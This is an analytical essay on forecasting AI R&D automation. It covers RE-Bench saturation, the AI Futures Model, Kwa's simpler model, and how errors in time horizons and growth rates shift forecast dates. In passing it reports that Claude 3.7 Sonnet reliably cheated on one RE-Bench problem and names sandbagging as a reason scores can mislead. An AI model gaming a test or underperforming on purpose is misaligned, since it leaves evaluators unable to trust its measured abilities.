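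One of Lifland and Jurkovic's methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other, benchmarks-and-gaps, began with RE-Bench. They used five of its seven problems, leaving out one that a model could succeed at by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. At the time, the best agents scored about 0.6, while the median person with eight hours scored 0.66. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score that would beat about 95% of human attempts. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a saturation date in 2026.

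That part of the forecast seems to have held up. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its RE-Bench runs in early 2026, although METR's pass mark is lower than 1.5. But most of the time in the forecast came after saturation. The table gives median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace of progress, from Lifland and from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

| What models would still have to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
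|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. The actual forecasts combined the full ranges and assumed that AI would speed up its own development, which gave medians of 2028 and 2032. So two sets of forecasters who roughly agreed about the benchmark ended up four years apart because they estimated the gaps differently. Their largest disagreement was over working without tests. Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence about that gap and estimated it from how much RE-Bench scores fell when agents could no longer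 keep the best of several tries.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach because people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they discover more gaps once models have closed the first ones. A reply on the same page accepts the warning but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch accepted the predicted date for RE-Bench saturation but argued that a model could reach that point and still be very far from a superhuman coder.

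The 2026 shadow evaluations support the objection, because Claude Opus 4.8 handled the engineering but showed poor scientific judgement. Nothing in the table covers scientific judgement. The definition of a superhuman coder leaves out choosing what to work on, so even a perfect forecast of superhuman coding would not have given a date for automated research.

Lifland and Jurkovic's code also had a bug. They wanted the speed-up from AI to build gradually, so that in one example progress would be 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code made it 3.06 times as fast, which made the median forecast about nine months too early.

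### Forecasting without time horizons

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. It still used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, would have to be.

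Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR published an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He left out time horizons because he thought they were too poorly defined to settle the value of a key parameter in the AI Futures Model. That parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get harder or easier, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

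Kwa's model follows *f*, the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate:

$$f=\sigma\big(v\,(\log CS-\log E)\big)$$

*C* is computing power and *S* is software efficiency, so *CS* measures the strength of the best AI. *E* is the strength at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with strength. People do the remaining tasks, and since there are fewer of them, each gets more attention. Software then improves at the rate

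$$S'=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

where *L* is human labour, *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute, and *β* sets how much harder each improvement is than the last.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Suppose AI could automate half of the tasks in January 2026, and 1/*v* is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range. To reach 99%, the odds must rise from 1 to 99, so *CS* must grow by a factor of 99³, or nearly a million. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so *CS* was growing 13-fold. At that pace, AI would reach 99% automation in about 5.4 years, in mid-2031. His full simulations, which include feedback and diminishing returns and mostly start below 50%, have a median of 2032.

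The same calculation gives 2.7 years when 1/*v* is 1.5, the bottom of Kwa's range, and 7.5 years at the top of the range. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses. He also thinks it is probably impossible to check the model against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

Test scores can still inform those guesses. Kwa suggests estimating *v* from time horizons, perhaps with a correction for real tasks, or from repeated trials of how much AI speeds people up. But METR found that its follow-up trial with developers had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back the work they expected AI to speed up most.

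The AI Futures Project also reduced its reliance on time horizons in August 2026. It said that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added versions of its model based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that current uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide 20x uplift. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model forecasts an automated coder in spring 2028.

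If actual uplift were 1.5x, the wait would be 26 months, and if it were 4x, about 13. The five-month doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That rise would give a doubling time of about two months, but the 1.25x was a median among heavy users and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

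### What a wrong starting level costs

If a forecaster starts from a time horizon that is *k* times too long, the forecast is too early by *d* log₂ *k*, where *d* is the time the horizon takes to double. Naam's 33-fold gap between horizons predicted from benchmarks and those on OpenAI's real tasks is about five doublings.

| Horizon overstated by a factor of | Doublings lost | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at seven months each |
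|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

The bottom row reflects Naam's estimate that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times. At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's suite and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a factor of only two or three. Part of this disagreement probably arises because Naam measured at an 80% success rate, where failures unrelated to task length shorten the horizon most.

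Before subtracting these months, a forecaster should check that the forecast doesn't already allow for them. In 2025 Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work but ten years on METR's scale, so he had already assumed a 20-fold gap. Replacing 20 with 33 would delay his forecast date by less than one doubling of the horizon, or under three months at the faster rate.

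A score near the top of a test suite can't justify any delay, because it gives only a lower limit on the horizon.

### Why a wrong growth rate costs more

An error in the estimated time horizon shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, but an error in the growth rate shifts it further with every doubling. If horizons double every seven months instead of every 3.6, each doubling takes 3.4 months longer. Over five doublings, the forecast is off by 17 months, about as much as a 33-fold error in the horizon itself would cause at the faster rate. Over 15 doublings, it is off by more than four years.

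Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a forecast that went wrong in this way. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies would be able to afford the computing power to train a transformative AI system. Her estimates of chip prices and companies' willingness to spend were fairly accurate, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was closer to 200%. That error understates efficiency by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five.

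The growth rate may also change. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability of at least 40% to a trend in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a probability of 10% to a trend in which every doubling takes 10% more. The next table shows both trends, starting with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | All the same | Each 10% longer |
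|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |
| 20 | 32 months | 72 months | 206 months |

The choice makes little difference to the forecast for five doublings, but for 20 it changes the forecast from less than three years to more than 17. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into 36 months, so the required horizon has little effect on the forecast.

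Past data aren't enough to determine which column is right. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability, from steady growth to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, but several curves fitted each of them well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

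### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to infer that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Adding 80% of the 0.9 increase METR measured to the old rate gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

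Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of predicting a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

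| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
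| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can keep speeding up AI research | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods in the first three rows leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate their productivity. The February date moves later if the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

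The methods roughly agree, but this is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent, because most of them depend on data from one company or on METR's reading of it. If the figure for overall progress were 1.3, the low end of what METR thought plausible, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, and little of the surprise would remain.

Filtering the simulations also treats the 1.7 as exact. Suppose, for illustration, that a speed-up this large had a 4% prior probability, that METR would find it 80% of the time if it was real, and that METR would report something similar 10% of the time if it wasn't, because of noise or a misjudged cause. The probability that the speed-up is real is then 25%. With a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 10%, it would be about 63%. The update therefore depends on how much one trusts the report, and Anthropic removed the report's most informative evidence.

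Lifland and colleagues also tried to work out why their model had been wrong. They considered different parameter values and changes to its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One plausible cause is the assumption that AI would not speed up research much before it could fully automate coding. This assumption had lengthened their forecast in December 2025.

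All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks ("top-expert-dominating AI") will arrive before 2028. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

### Arguments for a later date

Naam points out that progress on real tasks at an 80% success rate has been far slower than the benchmark trends. A forecast based on real tasks depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures kept doubling about every five months, agents would complete half of all month-long tasks by about the middle of 2029. The same calculation for the 80% horizon, which grew by only about three minutes between March and October, gives a date in the 2040s.

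The later date is very unreliable because it extrapolates a change of three minutes over 18 years. Even the earlier date is well after 2027, and completing half of all month-long tasks would not be enough to replace a research team. Anyone who expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 has to believe either that growth on real tasks will speed up sharply or that Anthropic's unreleased models are far ahead of what OpenAI was using in October.

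Economist Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may require data that only slow work outside AI can supply. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, rather than for training, probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

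Zvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

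### How past forecasts have done

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace on average, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction were much closer to their predictions. Yet by November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

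Other forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, especially in software. Cotra made predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by February those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative to her (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Redwood Research expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

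Forecasts of individual benchmark scores have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the best score was 81%. Some had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly towards a ceiling of around 90%. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark that may have lowered the score, in which case the forecasters' error was partly about the test rather than the models' ability.

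This record suggests more caution about slow forecasts for tasks that a program can check. It gives much less guidance about messy research, and it doesn't support adjusting forecasts by a fixed number of years.

### Which forecasts a low score should change

If a low score on long, well-specified tasks still stands after checks for faulty tests, weak elicitation and sandbagging, it should push back forecasts of full replacement, such as an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher. A company can't replace its engineers with agents that fail tasks easier than the engineers' work. The delay is usually modest. If agents' time horizon is half as long as the forecaster assumed, the delay is one doubling time, or about four months at the recent rate. A series of low scores from new models could justify a much longer delay, because it would also lower the estimated growth rate.

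A low score on work that requires judgement, such as writing an original paper, should raise a forecaster's estimate of *g*, the gap between passing tests and doing the job. Nobody has a reliable trend for how fast that gap is closing, so the forecaster should move the median date later and also widen the range. The case for moving forecasts of top-expert-dominating AI later is at least as strong, because such AI needs good judgement in every field.

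Forecasts of acceleration are different, because models can speed up research while still failing most long tasks. The essay *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, to double the speed of their R&D. Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed by autumn 2026. Around that time, according to Naam, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Doubling the speed of R&D isn't identical to doubling the speed of progress, but substantial acceleration seems to have arrived at horizons roughly 25 to 33 times shorter than the essay's guess.

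If models score low on autonomy but measured acceleration is high, that is a reason to expect further acceleration sooner, because it suggests that models don't need much autonomy to be useful. Redwood Research concluded that AI is more useful at a lower level of capability than it had thought.

Some forecasts no longer use autonomy scores. A new time horizon would not change the inputs to Kwa's model or to the uplift and revenue versions of the AI Futures Model. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration does use benchmarks, through the AECI, but it depends on how fast scores rise, not how high they are. A fault that lowers every model's index score by the same amount therefore does not affect the estimate, but one that lowers only the strongest models' scores, such as broken tasks that nobody can pass, would make progress look slower than it is.

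A public model's low score can also be accurate but out of date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its researchers may have stopped using the public model months earlier.
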